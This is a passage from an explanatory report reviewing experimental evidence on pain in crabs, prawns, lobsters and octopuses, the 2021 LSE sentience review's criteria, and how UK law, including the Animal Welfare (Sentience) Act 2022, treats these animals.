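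Later experiments support the original result. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* (Barr and Elwood, 2024) reports a test on the eyestalks of 72 glass prawns. Sodium hydroxide made 28 of 36 prawns flick their tails, while seawater made none do so. The prawns then picked at the treated eye with their pincers, sometimes using both at once with different movements, and largely ignored the other eye. Benzocaine reduced this grooming slightly but did not reduce the tail flicks. It was also more irritating than in the antenna experiment, causing tail flicks in 32 of 36 prawns.

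Barr and Elwood published this study after critics complained that nobody had replicated the antenna experiment. It supports the finding that glass prawns direct grooming at the site of a chemical injury, but it is not independent confirmation because it used the same species in the same laboratory. The work dates from 2006 and 2007.

Shore crabs and brown crabs also attend to injured parts, as prawns and hermit crabs do. *Aversive responses by shore crabs to acetic acid but not to capsaicin* (Elwood, Dalton and Riddell, 2017) reports that shore crabs scratched at their mouthparts after acetic acid and held a treated eye down for longer, but showed no aversive response to capsaicin. Brown crabs that had lost a claw to the twisting method used in some fisheries held the remaining claw over the wound during contests with rivals. This guarding is the most interesting of these observations because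 it occurred when another crab threatened the wound. An experiment could test whether crabs guard a wound in response to such a threat by comparing how much they guard it with and without a rival present.

Kuo, Sneddon and colleagues (2022) injected acetic acid into one arm of cuttlefish and timed how long the animals touched the site with their other arms (*Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*). Stronger acid led to more grooming, and lidocaine greatly reduced it. The groups had only five or six animals each, but grooming times did not overlap between the compared groups.

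In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested the long-held assumption that insects ignore their wounds. They touched one of each bee's antennae with a probe at 65°C. Over the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other for 0.8 seconds. After an unheated probe, the averages were 1.2 and 0.6 seconds. This method has an advantage over the acid experiments because a hot probe leaves no chemical for the bee to clean off. However, the effect was brief. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other whether or not the probe had been hot.

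Gibbons and colleagues argue that animals with severed spinal cords aim their movements only roughly at an injury, and that precise aim may need a brain, but the frog experiments contradict this. Gibbons and colleagues also point out that nerves from a bee's antenna run directly to its brain. The brain must therefore take part in the grooming, but this does not show that the bee feels anything, because a brain can also produce reflexes.

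### Numbing, sedation and relief

If grooming and escape are signs of pain, then a drug that relieves pain should reduce them, but a drug can do this in several ways. It can numb the injured part by blocking nerve signals before they reach the brain, sedate the animal so that it reacts less to everything, or relieve an unpleasant feeling. Counting how often the animal grooms or tries to escape is not enough on its own to distinguish between these effects.

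Sedation is the easiest drug effect to detect, because it also affects behaviour unrelated to injury. Numbing is harder to separate from relief. *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* describes one approach, used in rodents. The animals learn to avoid a chamber where they received an injection of acid or formalin. Timolol and clonidine suppressed this avoidance at doses that did not reduce nociceptive responses. Numbing should have reduced both, so the drugs appear to have acted on how aversive the injection was, although an effect on learning could produce the same result.

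Local anaesthetics such as benzocaine and lidocaine, which work by numbing, can change how injured decapods behave. Prawn farmers sometimes destroy a female's eyestalk to make her produce more eggs. In one experiment that Elwood reviews, 22 of 30 shrimps swam erratically after this procedure without lidocaine, compared with 1 of 30 that had received it. This shows that the swimming depended on nerve signals from the wound, but a local anaesthetic would block a pure reflex in the same way, so the result does not show that the shrimps felt pain.

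### Morphine in crabs

Morphine would be more informative, since it relieves the unpleasantness of pain in people. Mantis shrimps and a South American crab, *Chasmagnathus granulatus*, reacted less to electric shocks after morphine, and naloxone, which blocks opioids, reversed the effect in the crab. But morphine also made the crab less likely to flee from a moving shadow, which causes no injury, so the drug may have made it less responsive in general rather than relieving pain.

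Barr and Elwood tested in 2011 whether morphine relieves pain in shore crabs. They put the crabs in a bright tank with a dark shelter, where some received shocks. If morphine relieved pain, crabs given the drug should have been more willing than the others to enter a shelter where they would be shocked. Instead, they went limp and seldom entered any shelter for about the first ten of the 20 trials. Once they recovered, they avoided shocks as much as the other crabs did.

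This is good evidence that morphine sedated the crabs, but weak evidence that it does not relieve pain. The crabs could hardly move while the drug was acting strongly, and it had largely worn off by the time they could choose a shelter.

A later experiment avoids this problem. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) gave 96 crabs either morphine or water, and five minutes later injected one hind leg with acetic acid or water. Morphine clearly affected the crabs. Those given it spent less time pressed against the tank walls and more time picking at their mouthparts, and 20 of 48 made defensive displays, compared with 2 of 48 given water.

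The acid had strong effects too. Of the 72 crabs that received it, 25 rubbed the injected leg, 24 held it up off the floor and 42 shed it. None of the 24 crabs with water injected into the leg did any of these things. Morphine did not significantly affect any of the three responses. Of the crabs injected with acid, 19 on morphine shed the leg, compared with 23 given water instead of morphine. The crabs were active enough to rub and pick at themselves, so sedation is unlikely to have hidden a large analgesic effect.

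Elwood admits that if opioids had worked, researchers would have claimed this as support for pain in crustaceans. The opioids' failure must therefore count against crustacean pain to some extent, because if a result would make a hypothesis more likely, not getting that result must make it less likely.

Success and failure need not shift the odds equally, however. Suppose, for illustration, that morphine had a 10 per cent chance of working in crabs if they feel pain and a 5 per cent chance if they do not. Success would have doubled the odds that crabs feel pain, while failure would lower them by only about 5 per cent. The failure matters more if opioids are common in pain systems across the animal kingdom.

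There are reasons to think that morphine's failure in crabs only slightly weakens the case that they feel pain. Invertebrates may dampen pain with other chemicals, and Elwood cites an experiment in which steroids reduced a snail's response to heat. Morphine also weakens reflexes in rats with severed spinal cords, so an effect in crabs would not have been strong evidence of feeling. Barr and Elwood concluded in 2011 that criteria for pain should leave such chemistry out, but their conclusion would be more convincing if they had stated it before the morphine failed.

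### Lidocaine and aspirin in Norway lobsters

Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, tested two other drugs, lidocaine and aspirin, on 105 male Norway lobsters in seven groups of 15. One group was left undisturbed. Three groups received lidocaine, aspirin or no drug, and were then moved to another tank and back without a shock. The other three received the same drug treatments and a ten-second shock. The researchers dissolved the lidocaine in the water of the lobsters' home tanks and injected the aspirin.

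The analysis of behaviour covered 13 lobsters from each group. All 13 lobsters shocked without a drug flicked their tails during the shock, compared with 7 of 13 given lidocaine and 3 of 13 given aspirin. Neither drug changed how much the lobsters moved before or after the shock, which suggests that general sedation did not cause the reduction in tail-flicking. Shocked lobsters were not detectably more active afterwards than those that had only been handled.

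The aspirin result is hard to interpret. Aspirin reduces pain in people by limiting inflammation, but these lobsters reacted less during the ten seconds of the shock, and nobody has studied inflammation in decapods. Kasiouras and colleagues dissolved the aspirin in ethanol and did not inject any lobsters with ethanol alone, so the solvent or the injection may have contributed. The lobsters that received aspirin also had more lactate in their blood, a possible sign of stress.

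Kasiouras and colleagues correctly describe the tail flicks as nociceptive responses. Elwood likewise treats the tail flick as a reflex and does not count it as evidence of pain. Kasiouras and colleagues argue that the drugs would have had no effect if the current had simply stimulated the lobsters' motor neurons. This argument is not conclusive for lidocaine, which blocks the sodium channels that motor neurons also need to fire. The experiment shows that both treatments can suppress an escape response, which may be useful for welfare, but it does not test whether they relieve a feeling.

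### Octopuses that prefer the place where relief came

Seeking out relief is stronger evidence of pain than reacting less after a drug, because the animal must learn where its condition improved and later act on what it learned. Numbing or sedation alone would not make it go there. The usual test is conditioned place preference, in which an animal experiences a drug's effects in one of two or more distinct chambers and later chooses freely between them.

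Robyn Crook of San Francisco State University used this method on octopuses in 2021 (reported in D'Angelo, 2021, *Octopuses Have Affective Pain Experience*, International Association for the Study of Pain). Crook first recorded which chamber each octopus preferred. She then injected acetic acid into one arm and kept the octopus in its preferred chamber. Afterwards, these octopuses avoided that chamber, but octopuses injected with saline did not.

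In another part of the experiment, octopuses injected with acid in one arm received lidocaine at the same site while in a chamber they had not initially preferred. They later chose that chamber. Octopuses that had not received acid developed no preference for the chamber where they received lidocaine, so the drug was not pleasant in itself and attracted only injured animals.

According to Divernet's *Time to consider octopus feelings*, every octopus injected with acid used its beak to remove a small area of skin at the injection site. IFLScience's *Octopuses may feel pain physically and emotionally similar to mammals* describes recordings in which acid caused prolonged nerve activity that lidocaine quickly stopped.

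In Scientific American's *Octopus 'Teachers' Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, Crook says that the octopuses had to compare their pain with their normal state, and that this takes "a lot of conscious processing". Walters, who has criticised many other criteria for pain, praises the experiment as more careful than any previous one on an invertebrate. It is the best experiment described here, because neither a reflex nor sedation explains the choice of chamber. But Crook's claim about consciousness does not follow, because the octopus only needs a signal that marks one place as bad and another as better, and the experiment does not show whether the octopus feels that signal. The former addicts worked for doses of morphine they could not feel, which suggests that a reward can shape behaviour without awareness.

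Elwood wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet investigated whether crustaceans will give themselves analgesics, and warned that testing this would be difficult. Benzocaine stings at first, so a crab might learn to avoid the place where it received the drug. Morphine makes crabs walk less, so a crab might stay in the chamber where it received morphine only because it could not easily leave. Experimenters would need to count how often a crab actively enters the chamber rather than measure how long it stays. Elwood suggested adapting a method that lets crayfish dose themselves with amphetamines.

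## The 2021 LSE review and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022

The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) commissioned the LSE review because it had to decide whether animal welfare law should cover cephalopods and decapods. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers only vertebrates, but ministers can extend it to invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can experience pain or suffering. The government had also promised a new animal sentience law after the UK left the European Union, but had not settled which animals it would cover. Birch and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies and reported in November 2021.

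### The eight criteria and the grading scheme

Birch and colleagues revised Smith and Boyd's list of 1991. They looked for the following:

1. nociceptors;
2. brain regions that integrate information from different senses;
3. nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions;
4. chemicals, either the animal's own neurotransmitters or drugs such as analgesics and local anaesthetics, that change its responses to noxious stimuli in a way consistent with pain or distress;
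5. motivational trade-offs flexible enough to suggest a common currency;
6. flexible self-protective behaviour, such as tending a wound, that probably involves representing where on the body the harm is;
7. associative learning about noxious stimuli, beyond habituation and sensitisation;
8. signs that an injured animal values an analgesic or local anaesthetic, because it learns to dose itself, prefers a place where it can get the drug, or puts the drug ahead of other needs.

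The first four criteria concern the nervous system and the last four concern behaviour. Laboratory rats meet all eight, while jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any.

For each group of animals, Birch and colleagues rated their confidence that the group meets or fails each criterion. "Very high" means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means they are convinced although some doubt remains. "Medium" reflects concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" means there is little evidence either way, and "very low" or "no confidence" means the evidence is seriously inadequate or missing. A low rating therefore does not mean that the animals probably fail the criterion. Only criteria met with high or very high confidence count towards the overall grade.

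| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Clearly merits welfare protection |
| 5–6 | Strong | Welfare law should treat the animals as sentient |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Protection may be reasonable, for example if close relatives have stronger evidence |
| 2 | Some | Nobody should rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | Unknown if research is lacking; unlikely if good studies show that the other signs are absent |

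The confidence ratings measure how sure the reviewers are that an animal meets a criterion, not how strongly meeting it suggests feeling. For example, they had very high confidence that true crabs meet criterion 4. Part of the evidence came from the opioid experiments, although the reviewers accept that sedation may explain the results. The criterion requires only an effect consistent with pain relief, so these results can still count towards meeting it.

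### Results for ten groups of animals

| Group | Criteria met (high or very high confidence) | Medium confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | Very strong |
| Cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 5, 6 | Substantial |
| Squid and similar cephalopods | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 5 | Substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 | 7 | Unknown |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | none | Strong |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | 1, 2, 6 | 5 | Substantial |
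| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | 7 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | 7 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | 4, 6 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | 4 | Unknown |

Crump and colleagues' *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022), a journal version of the review's decapod half, gives the same totals for true crabs, hermit crabs and their relatives, and clawed lobsters and crayfish. In her foreword to the review, the Cambridge psychologist Nicola Clayton lists caridean shrimps, which include the glass prawns of the antenna experiment, among the groups with substantial evidence. But they meet two criteria, which counts as only "some" evidence on the review's scale.

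Behaviour contributes little to the decapod grades. Only true crabs and the hermit crab group meet any of the four behavioural criteria. Clawed lobsters and crayfish reach the "substantial" grade on evidence about nociceptors, brain regions and drug effects alone. In 2021 the evidence for decapod nociceptors was indirect and came mainly from decapod genes and from related animals such as insects. Elwood describes recordings from 2024 in which acetic acid triggered activity in the nervous systems of shore crabs, including the brain, although the experimenters did not identify the particular nociceptors.

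Hermit crabs and their relatives meet three criteria, with medium confidence on trade-offs. If a better experiment raised that confidence to high, they would meet four criteria but stay in the same band, so the dispute over the statistics of the shell experiments does not affect their rating. Criterion 6, self-protective behaviour, matters more because the crabs would meet only two criteria and drop to "some" if confidence in it fell to medium.

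Schnell, Browning and colleagues have since updated the cephalopod half of the review in *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026). Octopuses now meet six criteria instead of seven, cuttlefish six instead of four and squid five instead of four, while nautiluses still meet one. They now grade the evidence as "strong" for both octopuses and cuttlefish. They grade it as "substantial" for squid, although meeting five criteria would have counted as "strong" evidence under the 2021 scheme. An earlier manuscript gives totals of both six and seven for octopuses, and four each for cuttlefish and squid.

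The octopuses probably lost the point because Crook's experiment on pain relief lacked a control group. In the manuscript, Schnell and colleagues give this as their reason for having only medium confidence on criterion 8. No octopus received acid in one chamber and then saline, instead of lidocaine, in the other. Injured octopuses may therefore have chosen the second chamber only because they had not received acid there. The experiment is still good evidence that they learned to avoid the first chamber, but weaker evidence that they valued relief.

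### The argument for protecting penaeid shrimps

Penaeid shrimps, which include the main farmed species, meet only the nociceptor criterion. Birch and colleagues nevertheless recommended that welfare law cover every decapod and every cephalopod.

The review's main argument for protecting all decapods and cephalopods is consistency. The law protects all vertebrates, although scientists have looked for signs of sentience in very few vertebrate species, and much of the evidence for mammals comes from laboratory rats. If each of the roughly 15,000 decapod species needed its own evidence, most would count as "unknown" because nobody had tested them. Protecting only octopuses and true crabs would favour the animals researchers have studied most.

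They also make the precautionary argument that when the risk to welfare is severe, it is sometimes right to act before the evidence is conclusive. The UK did this in 1993, when it brought the common octopus under its law on animal experiments. The chairman of the government's advisory committee had written that the evidence did not allow certainty, but that the octopus should get the benefit of the doubt.

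The comparison with vertebrates is only partly convincing. Generalising from rats to other mammals is fairly safe because all mammals have a neocortex, whereas decapod brains vary greatly. Penaeids also belong to a different suborder from every other decapod in the table, which makes them the most distant relatives of the well-studied crabs. The grading scheme includes protection based on an animal's relatives only in the "substantial" band, two bands above the one penaeids are in.

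Precaution is the better argument for including shrimps and prawns. Elwood cites an estimate that people kill between 7.6 and 76 trillion of them a year, so leaving them out would be a very large mistake if they feel pain. It is less clear whether this argument meets the test in the 2006 Act, which requires ministers to be satisfied that animals "of the kind concerned" can suffer. The crab evidence helps if the kind is decapods, but there is very little evidence if the kind is penaeid shrimps.

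### Adding up overlapping criteria

In her foreword, Clayton asks whether some criteria tend to occur together, such as criteria 4 and 8, since both involve responses to analgesics. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 kinds of animal, 20 per cent are sentient. If 60 per cent of the sentient kinds and 20 per cent of the others meet a criterion, sentient kinds are three times as likely to meet it. In total, 120 sentient kinds and 160 non-sentient kinds meet it, so a kind that meets the criterion has a 120 in 280 chance of being sentient, or about 43 per cent.

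If a second criterion is equally informative and independent of the first within each group, 72 sentient kinds and 32 others among the 280 meet both, which raises the chance of sentience to 69 per cent. If the two criteria always occur together, all 280 kinds meet both and the chance stays at 43 per cent, because the second criterion raises the count without adding information.

In terms of odds, the rule is:

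odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence

Here the starting odds are 1 to 4 and each likelihood ratio is 3, so one criterion raises the odds to 3 to 4 and two independent criteria raise them to 9 to 4.

Some of the criteria overlap. An animal cannot have pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions (criterion 3) unless it has the nociceptors and the regions (criteria 1 and 2). Any animal that meets criterion 3 therefore meets all three, which is enough for a rating of "substantial" even without behavioural evidence. These were three of the four criteria that cuttlefish and squid met in the 2021 review.

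The team tried to limit double counting. Schnell and colleagues explain that Sneddon's 2014 list has separate entries for self-administering an analgesic and accepting a disadvantage to get one, while criterion 8 treats them as two ways of meeting one requirement.

Equal weighting causes a separate problem. If an animal meets three criteria that are each only 1.1 times as likely to be met by sentient animals as by non-sentient ones, a 20 per cent chance of sentience rises to just 25 per cent, even if the criteria are independent. Meeting a single criterion that is ten times as likely to be met by sentient animals raises it to 71 per cent, yet the grading scheme would put the animal with three weak signs two bands higher. Birch and colleagues recognise that the criteria differ in strength, calling criterion 8 particularly compelling and saying that criterion 1 could only ever be a small part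 of the case. They decided against numerical weights because, as they rightly say, any weights would be partly arbitrary, but counting every criterion once is also a choice of weights.

Elwood objects to the equal weighting too, and to the omission of long-term changes in behaviour that associative learning does not easily explain, such as the shocked hermit crabs' readiness to change shells. He also worries that a standard list might discourage research into new signs, and suggests studying, for example, how injuries affect fights. His point about the crabs is reasonable, because a change in how an animal values its home seems more informative than the presence of nociceptors. However, such changes are difficult to separate from sensitisation, which the reviewers deliberately excluded.

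Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, defend using a threshold to decide when to take precautions, but suggest revisions that would produce fewer false positives. The grades are best used this way, to help a government decide when to take a risk seriously. A grade of "strong" or "substantial" does not correspond to any particular probability that an animal is sentient.

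### Diggles and the standard of proof

In *Reasons to be skeptical about sentience and pain in fishes and aquatic invertebrates* (2024), Ben Diggles and colleagues reject the whole approach. Elwood quotes their complaint that supposedly authoritative reviews "cherry-pick" the literature and lack the rigour that policy needs. They compare the research to belief in the tooth fairy and argue that researchers should not use the word "pain" without unequivocal proof of sentience.

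Elwood accuses them of cherry-picking in turn. They cite Puri and Faulkes's failure to find grooming as a failed replication of the prawn experiment, but omit his 2017 study of acid on shore crabs. They also omit a 2012 experiment on another species of shore crab, in which crabs rubbed a claw injected with formalin and used it less. A fifth of them shed the claw, while none of the control crabs did. He counts six studies in which decapods responded to chemicals that are noxious to mammals.

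He is right that these omissions make the evidence look thinner than it is. The charge of selective reading is also weak against the LSE review on this point, since the review discusses Puri and Faulkes's failure to find nociceptors for acid and alkali. But a response to a noxious chemical may be only nociception, so six studies of such responses do not resolve the sceptics' main doubt.

Elwood replies that nobody can prove sentience in any animal, so demanding proof would rule out talk of pain in dogs as well. He adds that if pain can be neither proved nor disproved, we must accept that it is possible. This is true but too weak to guide policy, because it applies equally to jellyfish. Birch and colleagues instead ask for positive evidence, but not proof.

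Part of the disagreement may come from different starting probabilities. In the example above, two independent criteria raised the probability from 20 per cent to 69 per cent. Someone who started at 1 per cent and reasoned correctly from the same evidence would reach only 8 per cent.

### What the 2022 Act does

The original Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill did not include invertebrates. On 19 November 2021 the government announced that it would extend the Bill to all decapods and cephalopods, as LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports. Responding to the review by Birch and colleagues, the animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, said, "The science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". This was far more certain than the review, and broader, because the only molluscs the review assessed were cephalopods, not the snails, clams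 and other animals that make up most of the group. A later paper, *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, more accurately describes the evidence as complex and incomplete.

The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* became law on 28 April 2022. Section 5 defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than *Homo sapiens*, any cephalopod mollusc and any decapod crustacean. Penaeid shrimps and nautiluses therefore have the same status under the Act as octopuses and dogs.

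The Act requires the environment secretary to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee may report on whether the government is giving "all due regard" to the ways in which a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. It may recommend changes, but these must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The minister must lay a response before Parliament within three months, not counting periods when Parliament is dissolved or on a long break. The committee can choose which policies to examine, and the minister does not have to follow its advice. It cannot examine policy on matters devolved to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

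Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve. Unlike the 2006 Act, the 2022 Act sets no scientific test for adding them.

The Act does not ban any practice. Birch and colleagues had recommended bans on boiling or dismembering decapods alive, unless the animals are first effectively stunned with electricity or no more humane method is available. They also suggested reinstating an earlier ban on declawing, in which fishers remove a crab's claws and return the crab to the sea, and wanted to end the sale of live decapods to untrained buyers. According to the Animal Law Foundation, a campaign group, when the government recognised these animals as sentient, it said that industry practices would not be affected.

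Some retailers have changed their practices without a legal requirement. Tesco approved electrical stunning for whiteleg shrimps, a penaeid species, in July 2020. Elwood notes that by about 2021, one supplier reported stunning roughly 80 per cent of the whiteleg shrimps it sold to Tesco.

### The law since 2022

The Animal Welfare Act 2006 still does not cover decapods or cephalopods, and Crustacean Compassion's *Join the #PodSquad* used the Act's twentieth anniversary in 2026 to campaign for their inclusion. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which regulates animal experiments, has covered all cephalopods since 2012 but leaves out decapods. In 2023 the government began consulting on whether to add them, but PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole* still describes them as excluded.

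The rules on killing animals are broader. In England, a schedule to the Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations 2015 forbids causing avoidable pain, distress or suffering to animals that the main rules do not cover, including invertebrates. Anyone who kills them must also have the knowledge and skill to do it humanely. But in January 2026 the Shellfish Association of Great Britain (2026), a trade body, said the government had never explained what this means in practice. The industry body Seafish published voluntary codes for handling crabs, lobsters and prawns in August 2024, but these allowed live boiling, according to campaigners in IFLScience's *Boiling, freezing and pulling apart still legal for live lobsters*.

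The government took a clearer position in its Animal Welfare Strategy for England, published on 22 December 2025. It promised guidance on which killing methods comply with the existing rules, which would state that "live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that campaigners had threatened legal action. Local authorities and inspectors would be responsible for enforcement. The government also promised to gather evidence on how live decapods and cephalopods move through the supply chain, according to Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare*. Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?* reports that a ban is not guaranteed and that the government's target date for the strategy is 2030.

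In July 2026 the Animal Law Foundation and other groups wrote to the Welsh Government to ask for similar guidance. *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) summarises their argument that live boiling is already illegal because Wales has equivalent rules against avoidable suffering, the 2022 Act recognises decapods as sentient, and faster methods exist. A competent person can kill a lobster in ten seconds or less by splitting its whole body, while boiling can take several minutes.

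The 2022 Act gives this argument only indirect support, because section 5 defines "animal" for the purposes of that Act alone. The argument depends more on the word "avoidable", and on that point it is stronger for large animals than small ones. In an experiment that Elwood describes, researchers put dead decapods into boiling water and measured how fast they heated up. A brown crab's main nerve centre took 161 seconds to reach 26°C, the temperature at which the researchers presumed a live crab would be stunned. A small Baltic prawn took 8.8 seconds. Electrical stunning is not yet available for very small shrimps and prawns, and the researchers suggested that boiling might be the most humane way to kill them.
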